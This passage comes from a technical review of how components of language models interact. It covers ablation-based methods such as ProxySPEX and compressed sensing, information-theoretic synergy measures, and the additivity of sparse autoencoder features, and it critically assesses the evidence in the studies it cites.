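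The argument does not carry over easily to heads and neurons. Ren and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the task rather than the network's architecture, because a well-trained network has to cope with partly hidden inputs. Language models often process incomplete text, but they are not normally trained with some of their heads removed. Ren and colleagues also list exceptions, including an OR among many inputs. If many heads can replace one another, their interactions would have this form.

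### ProxySPEX: from random ablations to decision trees

Butler and colleagues add a second assumption, that a large interaction among several parts usually comes with large terms for its smaller subsets. They tested this on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For each of the largest terms SPEX found, they removed one part at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's term was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

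ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of runs:

1. It masks random subsets of the parts and records the model's output for each.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees whose predictions add up, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits first on part A and then on part B can represent a joint effect of the two.
3. It calculates the Fourier terms of the fitted trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough on the two tasks above.
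4. If it improves predictions on held-out data, it re-estimates the chosen terms by regression.

The third step works upwards from the tips of each tree. At a split on part A, the average of the two branches gives the terms without A, and half their difference gives the terms with A. For an AND of A and B, the branch without A is always 0. The branch with A is 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise, so it has a constant of 0.5 and a B term of 0.5. The average and half the difference together give four terms of 0.25, which match the first row of the table of gates.

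On inputs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It also reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It is weaker at finding interactions whose smaller subsets have no effect of their own. In an XOR, splitting on either input first doesn't improve the prediction, so a tree that grows one split at a time can miss the interaction. Simulations with isolated five-way terms confirmed that the trees do worse in such cases.

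### Pruning the heads of a Llama model

Butler and colleagues then applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They used 120 questions for fitting and the remaining 111 for testing. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). Each group had 96 heads, and they ran 5,000 random ablations per group.

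The aim was to choose which heads to keep after removing a given number. ProxySPEX chose the set that its fitted terms predicted would score best. The two baselines were LASSO, fitted to the same ablations, and a random search, which tried 5,000 sets of the required size and kept the one with the best accuracy on the fitting questions. The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy at all three pruning levels and in all three groups of layers.

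This is direct evidence that interaction terms help in choosing heads. However, Butler and colleagues show the accuracies only in a plot, and they used only 111 test questions. The standard error of an accuracy near 60% would be about 4.7 percentage points, so a small lead at one pruning level would mean little by itself. The consistency of the ranking across conditions is more convincing.

A group of 96 heads has 4,560 pairs, so ablating every single head and every pair would have taken 4,656 runs, fewer than the 5,000 random ablations that Butler and colleagues used. Random ablations still have an advantage for pruning, because they show how heads behave when about half of the others are missing and can reveal interactions among more than two heads.

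Butler and colleagues also used the fitted terms to estimate where heads interact. They divided the sum of the squared terms into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share due to interactions rose markedly in the deeper layers, especially for interactions within a layer.

Part of this pattern may come from the experiment's design. After ablating some of a layer's heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the output of the rest to compensate, doubling it if half the heads remained. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were present, which creates an interaction within the layer even if the heads are otherwise independent. They rescaled every layer in the same way, so the rescaling alone does not explain the rise with depth. Using accuracy as the score may also contribute, because accuracy is nonlinear and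 an answer changes only when the model's relative scores for the possible answers cross a threshold. Repeating the analysis without the rescaling, and with the logit of the right answer as the score, would show how much of the pattern remains.

### A search without interaction terms

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They assume that a task depends on only a few heads and that the effects of ablating those heads approximately add up. This lets them use compressed sensing, which recovers a signal with few non-zero values from a small number of measurements. Here the signal is the list of single-head effects. They ablate random sets of heads, with each head ablated about equally often, and fit a LASSO model, treating every interaction as noise.

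They compared their method with ProxySPEX in Llama-3.1-8B. Each method had to find five heads important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then ablated the five heads and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Heads searched | Ablated runs | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
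| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The linear method reduced performance on mathematics about as much with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, while searching more than ten times as many heads. Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. That is reasonable for finding a few important heads without many runs, but the comparison does not show that interactions are small.

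ProxySPEX had only 500 runs, a tenth of what Butler and colleagues gave it, which Bair and colleagues attribute to computing costs. Its trees need enough data to separate joint effects from noise, and 500 runs are few for 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs. However, the search covered only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that matter most. Ablating those two alone lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, so any method that finds both will score well, even if it doesn't represent interactions.

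The paper's figures also vary by more than the difference between the two methods. Compressed sensing and ProxySPEX differ by less than one point in the comparison, but elsewhere in the paper, compressed sensing with 300 runs lowers GSM8K accuracy by 52.4 points on average, 11 points more than it does in the comparison.

Bair and colleagues' own baselines suggest that interactions do affect which heads one should choose. One baseline ablates each of the 1,024 heads once and takes the five that do the most damage. The other removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again in its absence, and repeats this until it has five. If the effects added up exactly, both would choose the same heads. The resulting falls in accuracy were:

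| Task | Five largest single effects | Chosen one at a time, with retesting | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code generation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Retesting did more damage on every task, by 28 points for swearing and 16 for rhyming, though the table gives no margins of error. It takes 5,120 runs, compared with 100 or 200 for compressed sensing. Compressed sensing has no interaction terms, yet it nearly matched retesting for swearing, perhaps because joint ablations reveal heads that back one another up. It fell 25 points short for rhyming. A fairer test of interaction terms would give ProxySPEX and a linear model the same heads and the same runs, up to 5,000, and compare how well each predicts the damage from ablating sets of heads that neither was fitted on.

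## Synergy as information: what two components tell jointly and not singly

Ablation and patching test for joint effects by changing the model, while information-theoretic methods leave it intact. A researcher records the components' activity on many inputs and calculates how much it reveals about some target, separately and together. What the components reveal only together is their informational synergy. Recording activity takes far fewer runs than ablating every pair, but informational synergy does not necessarily predict interactions under ablation, as in the earlier example of a relay of two heads that carry the same bit.

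### Three equations and four unknowns

The entropy of a variable, written H, is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between A and Y, written I(A;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources, A and B, carry about Y into four parts. Either source can supply the redundant part, each source may have a unique part of its own, and the synergistic part requires both. The parts of this "partial information decomposition" must satisfy three equations:

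I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B

I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

The data determine the left-hand sides, but there are four unknowns on the right. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only a difference:

I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y) = synergistic − redundant

Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) note in *Multivariate information measures* that many researchers had used this difference to measure synergy. But like a pairwise interaction term, it can be zero because synergy and redundancy cancel.

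Williams and Beer get a fourth equation by defining redundancy with a minimum rule. For each possible outcome of Y, they calculate how much information A and B each provide about that outcome and take the smaller amount. Redundancy is the average of these minimums, weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

In their example, Y is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A reveals only whether Y is 2, and B reveals only whether Y is 1. Each alone provides 0.918 bits about Y, and together they provide the 1.585 bits needed to determine it. Under the minimum rule, 0.585 bits are redundant, because either source can narrow three possibilities to two. Each source has 0.333 unique bits, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic, because only the pair can establish that Y is 0.

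### XOR, AND and OR in bits

For the three logic gates, suppose that the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time. The minimum rule then gives:

| Gate | Each input alone | Both inputs | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The XOR is the earlier case of two coin tosses, in which all the information is synergistic. The output of an AND is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If A is 0, the output must be 0, but if A is 1, the output depends on B and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Since A is 1 half the time, learning A leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and supplies the other 0.311. B provides exactly as much information as A about each outcome, so all 0.311 bits are redundant under the minimum rule. The remaining 0.5 bits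 are synergistic.

The figures for OR are the same as those for AND because OR is AND with every 0 and 1 exchanged. Its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Mutual information depends on how often values occur together, not on which value is labelled 1.

Ablation distinguishes the two gates, because the interaction in damage is −1 for an AND and +1 for an OR. Two gates can therefore have the same information in every part but opposite interactions.

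The information can also change while the wiring and the ablation results stay the same. Suppose the prompts always turn both inputs of an AND on or off together, each half the time. Knowing either input is then enough to know the output, so there is 1 bit of redundant information and no synergy. On the prompts where both inputs are on, the interaction is still −1.

### Why knockouts separate AND from OR

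Intervention alone may not explain why ablation succeeds here. In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) argues that a measure of causal influence must use interventions, and divides causal influence much as Williams and Beer divide information. He measures a variable's influence by the largest change in the average output that setting the variable can produce. The redundant part is the smaller of the two inputs' influences, and the synergistic part is the additional influence that can be produced only by setting both inputs.

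Setting one input of an OR changes its average output by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the other input is 1. For an AND, the change is p. Setting both inputs changes either gate's output by 1. This gives:

| p | OR, redundant | OR, synergistic | AND, redundant | AND, synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

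At p = 0.5, the measure gives the gates the same score, even though it uses interventions. The scores differ only if one input value is more common than the other. An ablation experiment that starts with both inputs on and turns them off is the extreme case, p = 1.

The same function can also be called synergistic in one analysis and redundant in another. With p = 0.9, an experimenter must usually turn off both inputs to change the output of an OR, so Jansma counts its influence as mostly synergistic. In ablation studies, the same OR is the standard example of redundancy.

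Similar confusion can affect conclusions about real models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of triplets of features in a model of single-cell biology, and counts a joint effect as synergy if it exceeds the sum of the single effects. The joint effect exceeded the sum in 7 of 5,000 cases and was smaller in 4,703. The paper concludes that the model contains no higher-order gates that need several features at once. But an AND gate also produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, so the result is evidence against OR gates rather than AND gates.

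### How much synergy depends on the redundancy rule

The 0.5 bits of synergy in an AND gate depend on the minimum rule. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs cannot share any information, so the redundancy must be zero. Each input then has 0.311 unique bits, which leaves 0.189 bits of synergy. The three equations allow any value between these two, as long as no part is negative:

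| Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.289 |
| 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, give a stronger reason to doubt the minimum rule. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let the target Y be a copy of both. Each source supplies 1 bit about Y, and together they supply 2. The minimum rule counts 1 bit as redundant because A and B supply equal amounts of information about each outcome, even though the information is different. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Harder and colleagues propose that when the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources. Here that is zero, so each source has 1 unique bit and there is no synergy, which seems right for two independent components.

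No rule is generally accepted. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) prove in *Reconsidering unique information* that one well-motivated rule for two sources cannot be extended to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which favours the approach, acknowledges that some properties researchers want from a rule are incompatible. Another obstacle is the number of parts, which grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four.

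### O-information and groups of neurons

For larger groups, researchers often settle for the balance between redundancy and synergy. The O-information of n variables is

Ω = (n − 2) × H(all n) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except variable j)]

with the sum taken over every variable. It is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. Three copies of one fair bit have an O-information of +1, while the two inputs and the output of an XOR have −1. The corresponding value for an AND is −0.189, which is redundancy minus synergy under any of the rules above. O-information therefore needs no redundancy rule, but a value near zero can conceal large amounts of both.

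In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) introduced O-information as a measure of the importance of groups of neurons. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer, they looked for the groups that, together with the correct labels, had the lowest and the highest O-information. They checked every group of six neurons, then built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time. Redundancy dominated in the first layer, and synergy dominated in the last.

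To test importance, they reset the weights of the most synergistic neurons and retrained only those, with the other neurons frozen. They preferred this to ablation because removing neurons puts a network in a state that never occurred in training. The network lost less accuracy with the synergistic neurons than with random ones, or with neurons chosen by their individual mutual information with the label. This shows that the chosen neurons can learn the task, but not that the original network depended on them.

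Clauw and colleagues' estimates may also miss some synergy. They convert each variable to a normal distribution and then use a formula that depends only on pairwise correlations. In an XOR-like relation, these correlations are all zero, so the formula cannot detect it. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that fitting such pairwise models to simulated data consistently underestimates synergy, and more severely for larger groups.

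Liardi and colleagues also show that synergy should be measured against a baseline. When they drew random systems of eight normally distributed variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one in which redundancy dominated. Synergy could therefore dominate in a large group of neurons merely because it dominates in most possible systems. A difference in O-information between layers is better evidence than its sign in any one layer. Real systems may be more or less synergistic than random ones, and the paper leaves open which is more common.

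Their results for simple causal structures apply to circuits. O-information is never negative in a chain where each variable depends only on the one before, and never positive when independent inputs determine one output. A relay of attention heads is such a chain, so by this measure synergy never outweighs redundancy in it, however long it is. In an OR gate with independent inputs, redundancy never outweighs synergy, although either input is enough to keep the gate on.

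### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* links informational synergy to the effects of ablation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in a DeepSeek model. Experts are alternative modules, of which the model uses only a few for each token. The researchers used ten prompts for each of six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue.

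The analysis has three steps:

1. The model generates 100 tokens in response to a prompt. At each token, the researchers record one number for every head, the length of its output vector.
2. For each pair of heads, they calculate how the two lengths at one token predict the two lengths at the next. Because information can be redundant, unique to either head or synergistic at each of the two times, there are 16 combinations. They keep two of these, information that is redundant both times and information that is synergistic both times.
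3. They combine each head's results over all its pairs into a synergy–redundancy rank. A head ranks high if it has much synergy relative to its redundancy.

As a toy example of persistent synergy, suppose that the outputs of two heads are each randomly long or short at every token, but that whether their lengths match stays the same from one token to the next. One head's length alone predicts nothing about the lengths at the next token. The two lengths together predict whether the next two will match, and checking that prediction requires both of the next lengths.

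Heads in the middle layers ranked highest, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the human brain, where earlier research found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in the association areas between them. The pattern was absent from randomly initialised networks, and in Pythia-1B it appeared during training, so neither the transformer's architecture nor the measure itself can fully explain it.

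*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) gives some support for redundancy in early layers. It reports negative scores for groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older language model, and interprets them as redundancy. Its scores for pairs are all positive, but they equal the mutual information between the two heads, which is never negative.

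Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then ablated heads one after another, from the highest rank down or in random order. They measured how far the ablated model's predictions diverged from the intact model's on text the intact model had generated, so that early errors could not accumulate. The predictions changed more when they ablated the synergistic heads first, and mathematical performance suffered disproportionately. They also tested the effect of noise.

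Finally, they fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They trained only the synergistic half of the heads, only the redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. They scored each run by its best result across six checkpoints on a set of mathematics problems. Training the synergistic half worked best, with an advantage (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so it does not show how many more problems the model solved.

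The synergistic half's advantage over random heads is uncertain, because with five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 2.8. Its advantage over redundant heads is clear, but that could simply mean that redundant heads are poor ones to train, so the comparison with random heads is more relevant. The synergistic half had no advantage under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions.

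### Does synergy make these heads important?

The measurements record only the length of the vector a head writes, which shows how strongly the head responds from one token to the next but not what it writes. A name-mover head might write a vector of the same length whether it copies "Mary" or "John". Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification.

The scores are also only distantly related to the task, because they measure how well two heads' output lengths predict their own next values rather than the right answer. *Claims of emergence* requires synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task, so by its standard the scores are indirect evidence at best. The same paper points out that the scores cover only pairs of heads. If three heads carried some information only as a triplet, each pair would appear to have none of it.

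The redundancy rule the researchers used is also unclear. The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule, but *Claims of emergence* describes a simpler one that takes the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y) without separating outcomes. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the simpler rule would raise the redundancy from 0.585 to 0.918 bits and the synergy from 0.333 to 0.667 bits.

Harder and colleagues' objection applies to both rules, and rather closely here, because the target is the future state of the same two heads. If each head's output length followed a steady pattern independently of the other's, both rules could count part of this predictability as synergy. The 16-part analysis divides the information further, so the example does not show how much this affects the published ranks. A simple check would be to pair recordings of the two heads from different prompts, since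 any synergy that remained could not come from the heads working together. Information measures can also differ considerably even between similar systems, which is why Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) recommend comparison with random baselines in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*.

Layer depth is the most serious alternative explanation for the ablation results. The highest-ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas a random order draws from all layers. The larger effect could therefore come from removing many heads at the same depth, whatever their synergy. Depth could also reduce the effect, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which models lost little when researchers removed or skipped middle layers. Comparing high-ranking heads with low-ranking heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy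 from that of depth. The fine-tuning experiment needs the same control, because the layers that benefit most from reinforcement learning may differ from those that benefit most from supervised training.

Even with that control, the ablations would show only that synergistic heads matter, not that they interact. The experiment reduces all the pairwise scores to one rank per head and then measures the total damage, without measuring the interaction between any two heads. Measuring that interaction for pairs with high and low synergy in the same layers would show whether the informational score predicts its size or sign. The AND and OR gates suggest that the score may help predict the size but cannot be relied on for the sign.

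*Claims of emergence* calls the synergistic core "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration, but the evidence is not yet strong enough for that. Fernando Rosas co-wrote both papers, so this endorsement is not independent. No independent replication or layer-matched comparison appears to have been published.

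## Whether sparse features interact less than neurons and heads

Every method for measuring interactions starts from a list of components, and a different list can give different interactions for the same network. Suppose a score is y = ab, where a and b are both 1. Zeroing a, b or both lowers y from 1 to 0, so the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Now suppose the network also has a component c that holds the product ab, and y simply copies c. At that point in the network y depends on c alone, so there is no interaction. But the list is one component longer, and the multiplication has only moved to the earlier step that computes c. Ablating a and b before that step still gives an interaction of −1.

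The number of components needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, giving every product of inputs its own component takes 1,023 components, one for each Möbius term.

Choosing different parts can sometimes remove an interaction without changing the function being computed. For example, a and b interact in the product ab. But if p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2, then ab = p² − q². Since p and q contribute separate terms, the damage from zeroing both is exactly the sum of the damages from zeroing each alone. If neurons and heads are a poor way to divide up a network, some of their interactions may be avoidable too.

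### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to doubt that neurons are the right units for explaining a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains such neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlaps between features do little harm if each feature is rarely active, because few features are then active together.

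"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small ReLU networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. According to the paper, it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

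Superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, which can make the neurons look redundant. Suppose four neurons contribute equally to a feature, and a later component responds only if at least 60% of the feature is present. Removing any one neuron has no effect, but removing any two stops the response. Every pair of neurons therefore interacts, but a researcher who treats the feature as one component finds a single effect.

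Superposition also creates interactions between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap by about 0.31. Suppose a neuron that detects feature 1 subtracts 0.31 from its reading so that one active neighbour does not set it off. If both neighbours are active, the reading is 0.62, which leaves 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 after the subtraction, and the neuron responds although feature 1 is absent. Removing either neighbour stops the false response, so the two neighbours interact even if their meanings are unrelated. Such false responses are rare when features are sparse, but they can still happen.

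*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form, where x is the model's activation vector:

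feature activations f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the activations non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when more features are active or their activations are larger.

The reconstruction is a sum of features, but as with heads, the features' combined effect on the model's answer need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

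### How nearly the effects of features add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this with random ablations. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They kept or removed each feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) with equal probability, and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. After recording the model's score for 384 random subsets, they fitted an additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. Their measure is the share of the variation in the score that the best additive model cannot explain:

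additivity residual = mean squared error of the best additive model / variance of the score

They prove that if each feature is kept or removed independently, this residual equals the share of the variance that comes from interactions. If keeping and removing are equally likely, each pair contributes the square of its average interaction, divided by 16 times the variance, and larger sets contribute similar terms. For a score that depends on only two features, the residual is 0 for a sum, 1/3 for an AND or an OR, and 1 for an XOR. Squaring discards the sign, so the residual does not distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

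Ma and colleagues measured six behaviours in three models, with 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations. The median residuals were:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
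| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| IOI | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Adding up single effects therefore explains about 92% to 98.5% of the variance, which is a good result for the additive model. But variance is a squared measure, so the typical error is the square root of the unexplained share, or 12% to 29% of the score's standard deviation. The additive model also got the direction of the effect wrong in 4.5% to 13% of the test subsets, depending on the combination, for example by predicting that the score would rise when it fell.

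The residuals are much larger in early layers, where more nonlinear steps remain before the output. They range from 0.11 to 0.32 at the earliest layer tested in each of these models. For copying in Mistral, the residual falls from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The layers in the table are also favourable for Llama. At layer 27, its residuals are 0.256 for copying, 0.177 for IOI and 0.215 for greater-than, each roughly four or more times the value at layer 21. Any claim that features are nearly additive should therefore be limited to specific layers.

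### Learned features against arbitrary ones

A low residual could mean that the autoencoder found good parts, or only that the later layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size, in which case any parts would give a low residual. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the features with random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total. With three contributions, for example, one rotation replaces the first with (2 × second + 2 × third − first)/3 and changes the other two in the same way.

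The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated parts in all 18 combinations, on 100 prompts each, and it was typically about half as large. The gap was widest for gendered pronouns in Mistral (0.024 against 0.141) and was close to zero for greater-than in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

This is good evidence that the choice of parts matters. But even the rotated parts left only 2% to 18% of the variance unexplained, so much of the additivity does not depend on the autoencoder. The rotations also produce activations that no subset of the original features could produce. In the example with three contributions, removing the first rotated part leaves the first feature at 4/3 of its original strength. If the model responds less linearly to exaggerated features, that would explain part of the gap.

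Ma and colleagues did not compare features with neurons or heads, so their results do not show which kind of component interacts least. Kim and colleagues fitted linear models to random ablations of heads and explained more than 77% of the variance, but they studied different networks on another task and ablated most of the heads. A fair comparison would use the same prompts, layer and score, and match the size of the changes. Size matters because halving the amount removed lowered the residual in eight of the nine combinations that Ma and colleagues tried.

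### What pairwise terms add

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairwise terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse predictions, so the extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement.

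The additive model did much worse at predicting the effect of steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The score was the model's accuracy:

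| | Additive model | With pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity residual, or what remains after adding pairs | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Ordering error | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The ordering error is the share of the total squared difference in score between pairs of combinations that comes from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues prove that this error cannot exceed the residual when the model is the best possible of its kind.

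It is hard to say why steering is so much less additive. The directions act in 16 different layers, so the later ones change activations that the earlier ones have already altered. Accuracy is also a nonlinear score. The number of directions matters as well. In a smaller sample of combinations, the residual was 0.258 with six directions and 0.777 with all 16. (The last figure also shows that the 0.642 in the table is a rough estimate.)

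Adding pairwise terms helps less reliably within single subjects, which had only 100 questions each. Pairwise terms increased the unexplained share in five of the 14 subjects, most of all in law, where it rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Someone choosing a combination of steering directions should therefore test the combination itself.

### The same feature on different prompts

Ma and colleagues removed features while holding the prompt fixed. The effects of removing features can add up almost perfectly on every prompt and still change between prompts, because everything outside the 16 features changes too.

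Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B on many prompts and recorded the resulting change in all the logits. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activations, scaled by how active the feature is. If the later layers were linear and unaffected by context, the logits would also always change in the same direction.

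Hoang and colleagues found that sparse features rarely had one consistent direction of effect. Using three kinds of autoencoder, they studied features active in copying, rule-following and translation, and features that carry facts about which country a city is in. Only three of the 239 features selected for the first group of tasks had one consistent direction. Among the factual features with enough data, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did in the three autoencoders. Factual features more often had effects confined to a few directions (14% to 36% of them).

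This inconsistency is expected for copying, because a feature that helps to copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and of "car" on another. It means that the feature's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, not that the feature is badly chosen. The counts may exaggerate how often this dependence matters in practice, because Hoang and colleagues compared directions regardless of size, so a prompt on which the feature had little effect counted as much as one on which it had a large effect.

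### When a product becomes a feature

An autoencoder with a larger dictionary can turn an interaction into a single feature, as c = ab did. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler ideas.

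Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions that a first had learned from GPT-2 small. They could then describe each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The simpler directions explained 55% of the variance, so the split is far from exact. Larger dictionaries also contained features that smaller ones had missed. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

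How much a model's features interact therefore depends on which dictionary they come from. A behaviour that responds only to blue squares depends jointly on two features in the small dictionary but on a single feature in the large one.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the simple features and add the products to the decoder. Their example is "Starbucks". A standard autoencoder can give the company its own feature, or it can add "star" to "coffee", which would look the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE adds a separate direction for the two together:

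reconstruction = constant + sum over features + λ₂ × (sum over pairs) + λ₃ × (sum over triples)

PolySAE represents each pair of features by the product of their activations. Learning a direction for each of the 134 million pairs of 16,384 features would be impractical, so PolySAE squares 64 weighted sums of the activations instead. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together in pairs. For example, (u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² contains 2u₁u₂z₁z₂. This method adds about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters for GPT-2 small.

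Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four models and three kinds of autoencoder. They classified texts using the single feature that best separated the classes, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. PolySAE's features scored 8 points higher on average, with gains of 10.8 to 12.3 points in GPT-2 small but only 0.7 to 4.7 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Reconstruction did not improve overall. Its error fell in three of the 12 cases, rose slightly in seven and stayed the same in two. The products therefore seem to change which features the autoencoder learns more than they supply missing information.

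The evidence that the products are meaningful is mixed. Their strengths hardly correlate with how often two features occur together (r = 0.06), so they do not just record common combinations, but random strengths would not correlate either. A language model rated 12% of 70,000 pairs as highly interpretable. In a steering test, PolySAE's directions moved GPT-2 towards the intended combined concept more than standard ones did for 21 of 27 concepts. The test added the two features' ordinary directions but not the direction for their product, so it supports the features that PolySAE learns but not the interaction terms.

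### Splitting a head into directions

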